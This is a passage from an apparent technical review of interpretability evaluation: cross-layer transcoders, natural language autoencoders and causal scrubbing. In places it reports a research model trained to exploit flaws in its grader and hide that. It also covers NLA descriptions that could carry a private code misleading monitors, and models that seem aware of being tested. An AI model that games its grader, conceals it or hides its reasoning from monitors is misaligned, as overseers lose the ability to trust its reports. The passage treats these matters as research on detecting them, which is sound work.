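Lange and colleagues looked for the same bias in GPT-2 small by training CLTs and per-layer transcoders with similar settings. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They then used publicly available transcoders to compare attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the predicted token, but with the CLT, nearly all the contribution came from features in the first two layers.

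This is what we would expect if the CLT were skipping steps, but also if it were working as intended. A CLT is supposed to represent information once, where it first appears, even if the network keeps repeating it. Ameisen and colleagues found both effects on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features in layer 1. That made the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The CLT's graph did not show this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the interaction occurs in the network.

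Lange and colleagues' most detailed example is a passage from the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B has to continue "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of features appeared to combine to produce the answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the second group. Its features connected mostly to features in the first two layers that encode individual tokens or are always active, so its graph looked like pure memorisation.

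The present-tense features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, so they were not specific to the licence. Suppressing them changed the answer from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised.

These results show that the directions can affect the model's output, but they are weaker evidence that the CLT skipped a step. The features are in layers 22 and 25 of 26 and directly promote present-tense words, so changing them would almost inevitably affect the next word. The model may also really recall the licence by lookup, in which case the per-layer transcoders added structure that the model doesn't have. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma.

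Another commenter objected that the example may show only that one CLT failed to learn one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that missing features are the problem, and that the loss encourages CLTs to omit intermediate features of a computation. The toy network and the penalty support the claim that this can happen, but a single example for which the correct answer is unknown cannot show how often it happens.

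According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings. This makes it less likely that the findings are due to coding errors or chance, but replications that use cross-layer transcoders would share any bias in how those transcoders are trained.

### Does matching every layer limit the divergence?

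Olah argues that transcoders can differ only to a limited extent from the original model because they have to reproduce its internal state after each layer, using a single non-linear step each time. He compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but two that must also have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm.

This is a good argument against large divergences in per-layer transcoders, though the memorisation feature shows that a single step can still go wrong. The argument is weaker for CLTs. In the two-step example, the CLT reproduced the output of both layers on every input, but it calculated the second layer's output from the original inputs instead of from the first layer's output, so matching each layer's output does not show that a replacement model computes each layer from the one before.

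### Tests and fixes from 2026

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model. Their method activates exactly 360 features per token, and their division among the layers is learned during training. Compared with allowing ten per layer, this lowered the reconstruction error from 27.6% to 27.1% and raised the replacement score from 0.58 to 0.62. The third layer received 13.8 features on average, more than its low error seemed to require, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues relate the surplus in the early layers to Lange and colleagues' argument that early features can write to later layers efficiently.

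However, the sixteenth layer was the most active, with 14.4 features, so unlike the CLT for GPT-2 small, these CLTs did not concentrate most of their activity in the first layers. We can't tell from the improved scores whether the circuits skip steps, because a CLT that skipped a step but still produced exactly the same output would also score well.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders with those of the original MLPs. On Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3, and almost all of it came from features that closely resembled a single MLP neuron. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05. They also varied more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random starting point, which suggests that many of them reflect the training run more than the network.

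Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement from the MLP's own neurons by keeping only the most active ones and applying a small learned correction. Its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. So a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a closer output match, let alone the right mechanism. Transcoders were better at detecting specific two-word phrases, though it is unclear whether the original model represents these phrases separately.

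In two publicly available cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less similar to any single neuron in the original network. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combines the computations of neurons in several layers might not resemble any one of them.

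Part of the mismatch comes from the design of transcoders. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes along at most 50 directions, while an MLP can respond along many more. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replace the features with units that each apply a small linear transformation to the input and so can respond along many directions. On the 18-layer model, these units matched the MLPs' Jacobians substantially better than transcoders with the same L0 did. The match appeared to get worse as transcoders grew but was more stable for the new units. However, the new units have no fixed output direction, which makes the attribution graphs more unwieldy.

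Some evidence favours transcoders over sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a model with known internal features. The output directions that the transcoders learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, against 0.47 for sparse autoencoders. The paper attributes this to the fact that a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does to its inputs, which rules out some convenient but false solutions. However, the transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%, so it imitated the MLP considerably better than it recovered the MLP's features.

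Lange and colleagues propose limiting each CLT feature to the next few layers, perhaps five, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones. To test directly for a skipped step, they suggest blocking the signal that passes from one layer to the next in the original network. The behaviour should persist if the later layer only repeats information from the earlier one, and fail if the later layer depends on an intermediate result. This is easy in the toy network because e, f, g and h each have their own place in the residual stream. In a language model, a researcher would first have to find the intermediate result, and a CLT that skipped the step would not show where to look.

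## Verbal explanations scored by rebuilding the activation

Someone still has to describe what a transcoder's features stand for, but a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) generates its own descriptions. One language model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the score. Critics argue that this score can show which internal state a description refers to, but not whether the description is right about what the state does.

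### From an activation to English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
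- The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and outputs its guess at the activation.

The reconstruction score is

score = 1 − (average squared distance between activation and guess) / (average squared distance between activation and the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect guesses would score 1. All activations are first rescaled to length 1.

Training rewards the verbaliser for a small reconstruction error but doesn't require it to write readable English. When both parts started as plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the two parts on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Another Claude model wrote these summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This initial training gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4,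 and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style helped keep the descriptions readable.

As the score rose, known facts became easier to recover from the descriptions, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also included made-up details. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking any hypothesis by other means.

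### The argument, step by step

The objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* runs as follows:

1. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only has to know which activation it is. Any words that single out the right region of activation space will do.
2. A description can contain an *identifying* clause, which picks out the state, and a *characterising* clause, which says what the state does.
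3. If the identifying clause is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the characterising clause leaves the score unchanged, so the score gives that clause no support.
4. If the characterising clause does change the reconstruction, it earns credit for moving the guess closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.
5. A false clause that leads to the same region therefore scores as well as a true one.

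A high score would then show that the description identifies the state, but not what the state does. The paper's example is a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose the reconstructor needs only the clause about these words, and the state does soften bad news. The three descriptions below then get the same score, but they predict different results if a researcher suppresses the state.

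| Description | Prediction if the state is suppressed |
|---|---|
| Active on "sorry"; the model is deciding to soften bad news | Blunter bad news |
| Active on "sorry" | None |
| Active on "sorry"; the model is estimating the reader's social class | Less adjustment to the reader's class |

Step 2 is the easiest to dispute, because the same words can both identify an activation and predict what the model will write, as in "The model plans to end the next line with 'rabbit'." If describing a false plan leads the reconstructor to a different activation, the explanation's score falls. The paper accepts that such words can change the reconstruction, but replies that the score rewards them only for that effect. This is right about what the score measures, but only experiments can show how often false clauses score as well as true ones in a trained NLA.

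### Swapping the meanings of words

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of the point. Take a trained NLA and make its verbaliser write "rewarded" wherever it would have written "penalised", and the reverse. Then make the reconstructor undo the swap before it reads. If V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ the swap, the round trip is

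(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The rebuilt activations and the score stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions now gets the opposite message. Even a perfect score cannot rule this out by itself.

The proof doesn't show that training produces such swaps, and starting from ordinary English makes them less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is evidence against a private code. Private codes did develop in Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), in all five standard runs of a small artificial test where the true content of every activation was known. The reconstructor relied on false wording, and most of that reliance disappeared when a separately trained reconstructor used the same text.

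Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that needs no code. They started one NLA from deliberately implausible descriptions. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's.

The score can also fail to reward a true statement. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) imagine an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. If the reconstructor then guesses "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. With the same guess but no description, the four possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description doesn't improve the score. Lek,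 Xia and colleagues propose a different training signal that does reward such information.

### How the score treats false claims about the text

Claims about the text the model was reading are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time from the descriptions for Opus 4.6 and found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score has some connection with truth. However, deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, as the critics would expect if the score rewards closeness. Both trends were noisy, and none of the claims was about what a state does.

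Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though it should gradually fall if false claims contribute less to reconstruction. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of claims. Some of these claims may still be true of the activation. For instance, the activation could encode a plan to write "rabbit", which the text wouldn't support until the model wrote the word.

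To test how much the score depends on individual claims, Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's descriptions with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction clearly worse. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases in a check where the topic was known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved the score, but masking their content words lowered it sharply, so the score seems to depend more on the gist of a description than on its details.

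Denamganaï directly measured the difference between identifying and describing, using activations that the language model Qwen2.5-7B produced while reading 96 real conversations between users and a chatbot. A judge, itself a language model, read the NLA's description of an activation and had to pick the true summary of the conversation from a list. When the false summaries came from other conversations, the judge scored 86%, where guessing would give 50%. When the false summaries were copies of the true one with one or two facts changed, it scored 62%, and it scored 56% even with a description of an unrelated conversation. A judge that read the conversation itself scored 99.9%. The descriptions identified the conversation fairly well but gave little information about which details were true.

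### Earlier scores for descriptions of neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in GPT-2. They gave a language model the passages where a neuron was most active, and it wrote a description of what the passages had in common. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activation on other text.

Predicting a neuron's activation from a description tests the description, since a bad one will predict badly. But as Bills and colleagues pointed out, the test can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that accompanies it. If a neuron responds to Canadian place names and the test passages mention Canada mostly in winter, the description "snow" may predict its activation well but fail on passages about summer. Even a perfect prediction would show only when the neuron is active, not how its activity affects the output.

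*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these descriptions by intervening on the neurons. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts in the descriptions.

### What the Dallas intervention can show

The critics' standard for a good test is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph had suggested that the model reaches "Austin" through a Texas feature, and swapping that feature for a California one made the model answer "Sacramento". The swap could have failed if the model had reached "Austin" without using the Texas feature. A reconstruction score does not test a description in this way. "The state where Dallas is" and "the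 Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, so a reconstructor that recovered only what they share would give them equal scores, though only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

The intervention also leaves some questions unanswered. The features belong to a replacement model, even though the answer comes from the original. A state that is equally active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso could represent Texas or a group of cities, as the paper notes in a later discussion. The swap also suppresses the Texas feature and adds a California signal at the same time. Adding a strong California signal might produce "Sacramento" by a route that the model doesn't normally use, like the dormant directions that patching can activate. Suppressing the Texas feature alone would be a cleaner test of whether the model depends on it.

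### Descriptions that also pass an intervention test

The best reply on behalf of NLAs is that nobody has to stop at the reconstruction score. A description that passes an intervention test as well has earned more trust, and the reconstructor makes such tests cheap to set up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They then took these steps:

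1. Edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Rebuild an activation from each version and subtract the original version's from the edited one's.
3. Add the difference, suitably scaled, to the model's activation at the end of the first line.

With a large enough change, "rabbit" disappeared, and the second line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not have this effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on a different layer.

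Adding a "mouse" signal might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than a random change to the activation did, although the edit contained no instruction to give an odd number. But the setting was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

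*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that these experiments connect the state to the behaviour. It questions whether they justify calling the state a "belief", since the added signal may work like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The paper raises the same objection to the claim that a model is aware it is being tested. NLA descriptions mentioned tests more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce these mentions. A state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same results.

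The paper suggests using edit-and-steer as a routine check. If editing a characterising clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the clause counts as unverified. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and checks whether it behaves as the clause predicts. The two published examples are encouraging, but too few to show how often high-scoring descriptions would pass. It would also help to make the same edit where the NLA reports no plan. If "mouse" appeared there just as often, the steering would provide little evidence about the original description.

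A close reconstruction may not preserve the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, trained small modules to edit a model's activations so that it would respond as if its prompt had been different. Modules trained to match the target activations closed 20.4% of the gap in one model's output probabilities, while modules trained to match the outputs closed 47.8%. In a second model, matching the activations made the outputs worse than no edit. Like the activation-matching objective, the reconstruction score for NLAs measures distance between activations, although these modules were not NLAs.

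### Whether the descriptions help to predict behaviour

A description could be useful even if no one can verify its individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an automated investigator to find out what caused a deliberately misaligned model's behavior. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. With an NLA, the investigator could find the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data, but with earlier tools it could not do so reliably. This is good evidence that NLAs can reveal hidden knowledge, at least in a model trained to have an unusual secret.

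The results for ordinary behaviour are less favourable. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original NLA paper. NLA descriptions did not improve the predictions. For Gemma-3-27B, the predictor's chance of ranking a true claim above a false one was 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808 with the descriptions added. Among the edits that did change behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. These tests edited prompts rather than activations, and the transcript already gave the predictor a lot of information. But they suggest that the characterising clauses a researcher most needs are rare, whether true or false.

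Denamganaï's second experiment tested for a cause that the transcript doesn't reveal. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it named the answer the model would have given anyway. Telling these cases apart from the model's outputs required a separate run without the hint. A linear probe could find the difference in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Judges who read them closed at most 8% of the distance between their baseline and a perfect score. The descriptions did not even help the judges tell which kind of hint the prompt contained, so the NLA had omitted the cause entirely at this point in the text.

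## Causal scrubbing: testing a hypothesis by swapping activations it calls equivalent

*Causal scrubbing* tests whether a description is right about the information a part of a network carries, which a reconstruction score does not. Suppose the hypothesis is that a part records only whether a number is above 3. If that is true, swapping its activation on 5 with its activation on 8 should not hurt the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps of this kind that an explanation permits, many of them at once, and measures how much of the performance remains. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022.

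### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

The researcher first draws the network's computation as a graph. They then draw a second graph, the *interpretation*, which shows the simpler algorithm that the network supposedly follows, and match each of its nodes to a node in the first graph. This matching specifies which component represents which feature of the input, but not how the activation encodes that feature, so there is no alignment map to learn. A researcher who leaves a component or connection out of the interpretation is claiming that it doesn't matter.

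In Redwood Research's main example, the network reads three numbers. Component A checks whether the first is above 3, and component B checks whether the second is. The output is true if either check succeeds. A third component, C, has no bearing on the answer. Two inputs are equivalent for a component if its feature has the same value on both, so (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are equivalent for A but not for B. The test then works backwards from the output:

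1. Pick a random reference input from the dataset and note its right answer.
2. For the output component, pick a random input on which the interpretation gives the same result as on the reference input.
3. For each component that feeds into the output according to the hypothesis, pick a new random input that is equivalent, for that component, to the one chosen in step 2. Continue in the same way back to the network's input.
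4. For components that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use the activations from any random input.
5. Compute the network's output from this mixture and compare it with the right answer from step 1.
6. Repeat many times and average the loss.

If a component feeds two others, the procedure can give each of them that component's activation from a different input. This makes the test more demanding, but in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

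The score is the share of the loss recovered:

recovered loss = (scrubbed loss − shuffled loss) / (network's loss − shuffled loss) × 100%

The shuffled loss is the network's loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means that the scrubbed network did no better than if its outputs were unrelated to the answers. Scores can also be negative or above 100%.

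### A true and a false hypothesis about the same circuit

Suppose the dataset contains four equally likely inputs:

| Input | A | B | Network's output and right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) | true | true | true |
| (8, 0, 4) | true | false | true |
| (1, 7, 2) | false | true | true |
| (2, 1, 9) | false | false | false |

The true hypothesis is that A checks the first number and B the second. A false hypothesis reverses the two. Both predict the right output for every input, because "or" gives the same result in either order.

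Suppose the input is (8, 0, 4) and step 2 picks the same input again. Under the true hypothesis, A's activation could come from (5, 6, 7) and B's from (2, 1, 9). A is still true and B is still false, so the output is still true. Under the false hypothesis, A is supposed to check the second number, so its activation could come from (2, 1, 9), where the second number is also too small. B is supposed to check the first number, so it could keep its activation from (8, 0, 4). Both are now false, so the network gives the wrong answer.

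The true hypothesis recovers 100%, since none of its swaps can change the answer. Under the false hypothesis, A and B are each equally likely to be true or false whatever the reference input is, so the output is true three-quarters of the time regardless of the right answer, and the error rate is 37.5%. Shuffling the answers gives the same error rate, so the false hypothesis recovers 0%.

Ablating everything outside the circuit would not have separated the two hypotheses, because under both, the circuit consists of A, B and the output, and ablating C does no harm. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ablations are suited to testing which components matter, but not what information each one processes. In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis determines which swaps must be harmless. A more specific hypothesis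 usually permits more swaps, which makes its test harder to pass.

### Scores on trained networks

Redwood Research tested causal scrubbing on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it has been opened. The recovered loss was 88% when the hypothesis included details of how the first two heads work, 84% when it instead included details about the third, and 72% when it included both.

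The full hypothesis's score of 72% means little without comparisons to other losses, and it should not be read as the share of the mechanism the hypothesis captures. The score corresponds to a loss of 1.22, compared with 4.30 when the answers are shuffled. The shuffled loss is so high because the network is nearly always certain of its answer. A model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability that it was balanced, which is about the proportion of balanced strings, would have a loss of only 0.57 and score 87% on the same scale. The hypothesis is still informative, because the scrubbed network makes very confident predictions and confident mistakes increase the loss heavily.

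The method also exposed gaps in a well-known explanation of *induction heads*, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then at a second "urs" the induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and predicts it again. According to this explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head attends to the token marked "urs".

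*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on a two-layer language model, with 0% set as the loss when the induction heads' outputs came from an unrelated text. The account's claims about the heads' queries, keys and values recovered 51%, 79% and 90% when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together. Allowing for the usual behaviour of other first-layer heads raised the combined score to 62%, and letting the heads match up to three tokens raised it to 76%. Leaving four of the first-layer heads unscrubbed raised it to 91%. The researchers then replaced part of that exemption with a more specific claim, and preferred this version despite its lower score of 86%. Their preference was reasonable because exempting more of the network from swaps generally raises the score without explaining anything, and a hypothesis that permits no swaps scores 100%.

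Variengien, one of the researchers behind the name-completion circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing. The circuit kept 50% of the network's logit difference, compared with 87% in the original ablation test. A stricter version, which also limited the paths through the MLP layers, kept 22%. Results varied widely between sentences, but with 100 sentences the standard error of the 50% figure should be about six points. Variengien thinks the score probably dropped because resampling did more damage here than mean ablation, and because causal scrubbing tests individual paths instead of whole heads. He concluded that the explanation was not as good as he had thought, but he did not think the scores were low enough to seriously undermine the paper's claims.

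### False hypotheses that pass

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small computations whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a certain order, and they tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. Hypotheses equivalent to the true order had a scrubbed loss of about 0. The others had higher losses, which tended to increase with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong.

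But some wrong or incomplete hypotheses passed. If a hypothesis specifies only that a part of the network sorts a list, causal scrubbing can't show which sorting algorithm the part uses. The researcher can test a particular algorithm by giving its intermediate steps their own nodes. Scheurer and colleagues warn that this limitation is easy to forget when one algorithm seems obvious. In their example, the hypothesis described a simpler calculation than the one the program performed, but the two always gave the same result on digits from 1 to 9, and the scrubbed loss was 0. A commenter noted that the results can differ when one number is positive and the other negative.

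A more serious problem is that errors can cancel. In one example, the right answer is the sum of several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The program mistakenly adds 2 to every sum, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis says that the last number is irrelevant, which allows that number to be swapped freely:

| Last number | After the swap | Original error | Error after the swap |
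|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, although half the swaps change the output. This result depends on the choice of loss. With squared errors, the average would have risen from 4 to 6, so the score would have fallen below 100%.

In a second example, the right answer is the XOR of two bits, but the program returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. Under the false hypothesis, the program returns the second bit, and the scrubbed program is also wrong half the time. Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100% recovered, but shuffling the answers gives the same error rate, so the formula would divide zero by zero. The example with the sum is more convincing because its program does much better than chance.

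In both examples the program does its task imperfectly, so swaps can improve some answers. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual inputs. Commenters suggested comparing the scrubbed output directly with the original output, which in the sum example would show an average change of 1. One objection was that an explanation would then also have to reproduce random interference inside the network, even if the researcher only wants to know why the network performs well. That is a reason to report both the loss and the change in output, since a change that doesn't affect the average loss may still matter on other inputs.

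The hypothesis can also supply right answers that the network can't produce. Suppose a network guesses yes or no on easy questions and outputs "I don't know" on hard ones. Suppose also that, under a false hypothesis, its output on a hard question represents the right answer. If that answer is yes, the test may replace "I don't know" with the output from an easy question on which the network guessed yes. The scrubbed network then gets some hard questions right, although the original can't answer any. A flexible alignment map can similarly supply a computation that the network never performs.

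Redwood Research describes two less contrived ways for an incomplete hypothesis to score well. First, it can leave out components that make the right answer less likely, as some heads in GPT-2 small do with the right name. Scrubbing these components improves performance, which can hide the damage from leaving out something useful. Second, swapping correlated signals separately can average out noise that would have harmed the network's performance. In the bracket checker, splitting the input to one head into parts and swapping them separately raised the score from 77% to 84%, although it should have made the test harder. Redwood Research expects that adversarially chosen additions to a hypothesis could expose many of these omissions.

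The choice of data also limits the test. If two features always occur together in the dataset, they divide the inputs into the same groups, so causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. For example, the mistaken explanation of the two-input network, in which X2 is the cause instead of X1, would pass if X1 and X2 were always equal. A feature can also be so specific that only one text in the dataset has it. That text can then be replaced only with itself, so the claim passes without being tested.

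### Is the test too strict?

A commenter on Redwood Research's post worried that causal scrubbing is too strict about what counts as a real circuit. In the bracket checker, a small inaccuracy in the hypothesis can greatly lower the score. The third head classifies a string as unbalanced if it detects a fault at any position, and the test can draw up to 42 positions from different strings. Suppose the hypothesis is slightly wrong about what counts as a fault, so that each position has a 2% chance of causing a false alarm. With 42 independent positions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴², or 57%, so the scrubbed network would reject most balanced strings of that length.

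One of the method's developers replied, in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, that a hypothesis of this form implies all the permitted swaps are harmless, so it can't be strictly true if they do harm. This seems right, but it leaves open how useful an approximate explanation is. The developers said they were unsure about this too, and a few months after publication one of them wrote that he no longer knew how to interpret scores like 20% or 50%.

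Redwood Research also acknowledges an inconsistency in the method. It swaps activations only when a feature has exactly the same value on both inputs, yet researchers accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. For a continuous feature, such as the proportion of opening brackets, a researcher may want to swap inputs with nearly equal values, but the exact rule forbids this. If no two inputs have exactly the same value, nothing gets swapped, which can make the test too lenient. Redwood Research experimented with a version in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, but had not settled how to combine two such hypotheses.

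### Comparison with interchange interventions

An interchange intervention usually changes the value of the feature that an activation represents, both in the network and in the proposed algorithm, to test whether that change has the effect it should. Causal scrubbing changes only the network, in ways that should leave the algorithm's values the same, to test whether supposedly irrelevant differences affect the network's behavior.

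Causal scrubbing can fail to reject a false claim that a component does something. Suppose component C does nothing, but someone claims that A, B and C each carry the whole input and that the output reads the answer from C. Under this claim, no two different inputs are equivalent for any of these components, so scrubbing leaves their activations unchanged and the claim scores 100%. Replacing C's activation with one from an input with a different answer would refute the claim, because the output would not change.

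Interchange interventions can miss errors when researchers patch only one component at a time. For example, suppose a network has five identical components that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and a majority vote determines the output. Under a false hypothesis, two components check only for "at least 5", two check only for "at most 10", the fifth checks both, and the output is true if at least four checks succeed. With the inputs 1, 7 and 18, this hypothesis correctly predicts the result of every patch to a single component, because no such patch changes the network's majority or the false algorithm's output.

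Causal scrubbing changes several votes together. On the input 7, it can replace the first two components' activations with those from 18, since both numbers are at least 5, and the next two components' activations with those from 1. Four of the five components then vote no. Across all the permitted swaps for 7, the network gives the wrong answer in 5 out of 16 cases. Patching several components at once would also reveal the error, and later versions of interchange interventions allow this.

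| False hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| A and B the wrong way round | Detected (0% recovered) | Detected (IIA of 62.5%) |
| A, B and C all carry the whole input, and the output reads C | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong checks in the voting network | Detected | Missed with single patches, detected with several |
| The last number in the sum is irrelevant | Missed | Detected |
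| X2 is the cause, when X1 and X2 are always equal | Missed | Missed |

Interchange interventions detect the error in the sum because they compare the network's output with the algorithm's on each trial, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. Both interchange interventions and causal scrubbing check only the final output, not whether the intermediate steps have the right values after an intervention.

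### Later use

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) introduced a related test in which the hypothesis is a set of important paths. When the test rejects a hypothesis, it also shows which of the supposedly unimportant paths caused the discrepancy, so the researcher can revise the hypothesis.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, wrote in a later comment on Redwood Research's post that few people had built on the method. He thought this was because it is annoying to implement, makes explanations look bad, and serves a purpose that the field doesn't prioritize much. The poor scores helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research. Another commenter replied that people had used the method with some success on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up well.

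Surveys still present causal scrubbing as a standard test. Barez and colleagues list it alongside interchange interventions as one of two popular ways to check a causal claim. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that it involves fewer interventions than other methods because the hypothesis restricts which ones are allowed.

Causal scrubbing's use of resampling may have spread further than the full procedure. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies the name to a simpler test on networks that decode speech from brain activity. The researchers took activations from one kind of speech and inserted them while the network decoded another, for example from spoken to imagined speech. They kept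 16 channels, a quarter of the time steps, or both, and filled in the rest from a random example. This tests whether the retained activations are enough for the decoding, but the hypothesis doesn't specify what information they carry, so it doesn't define which inputs are equivalent and can be swapped.

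## Controls, held-out interventions and statistical tests

The bracket checker's causal scrubbing score of 72% was easier to interpret once we compared it with the 87% a model would get by ignoring the brackets. Most interpretability scores come without such a comparison. Researchers can supply one by applying the same method to a network that lacks the mechanism, or to one built to contain it. They can also commit to predictions in advance, let an adversary choose the ablations, or calculate the score's uncertainty.

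### The same method on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

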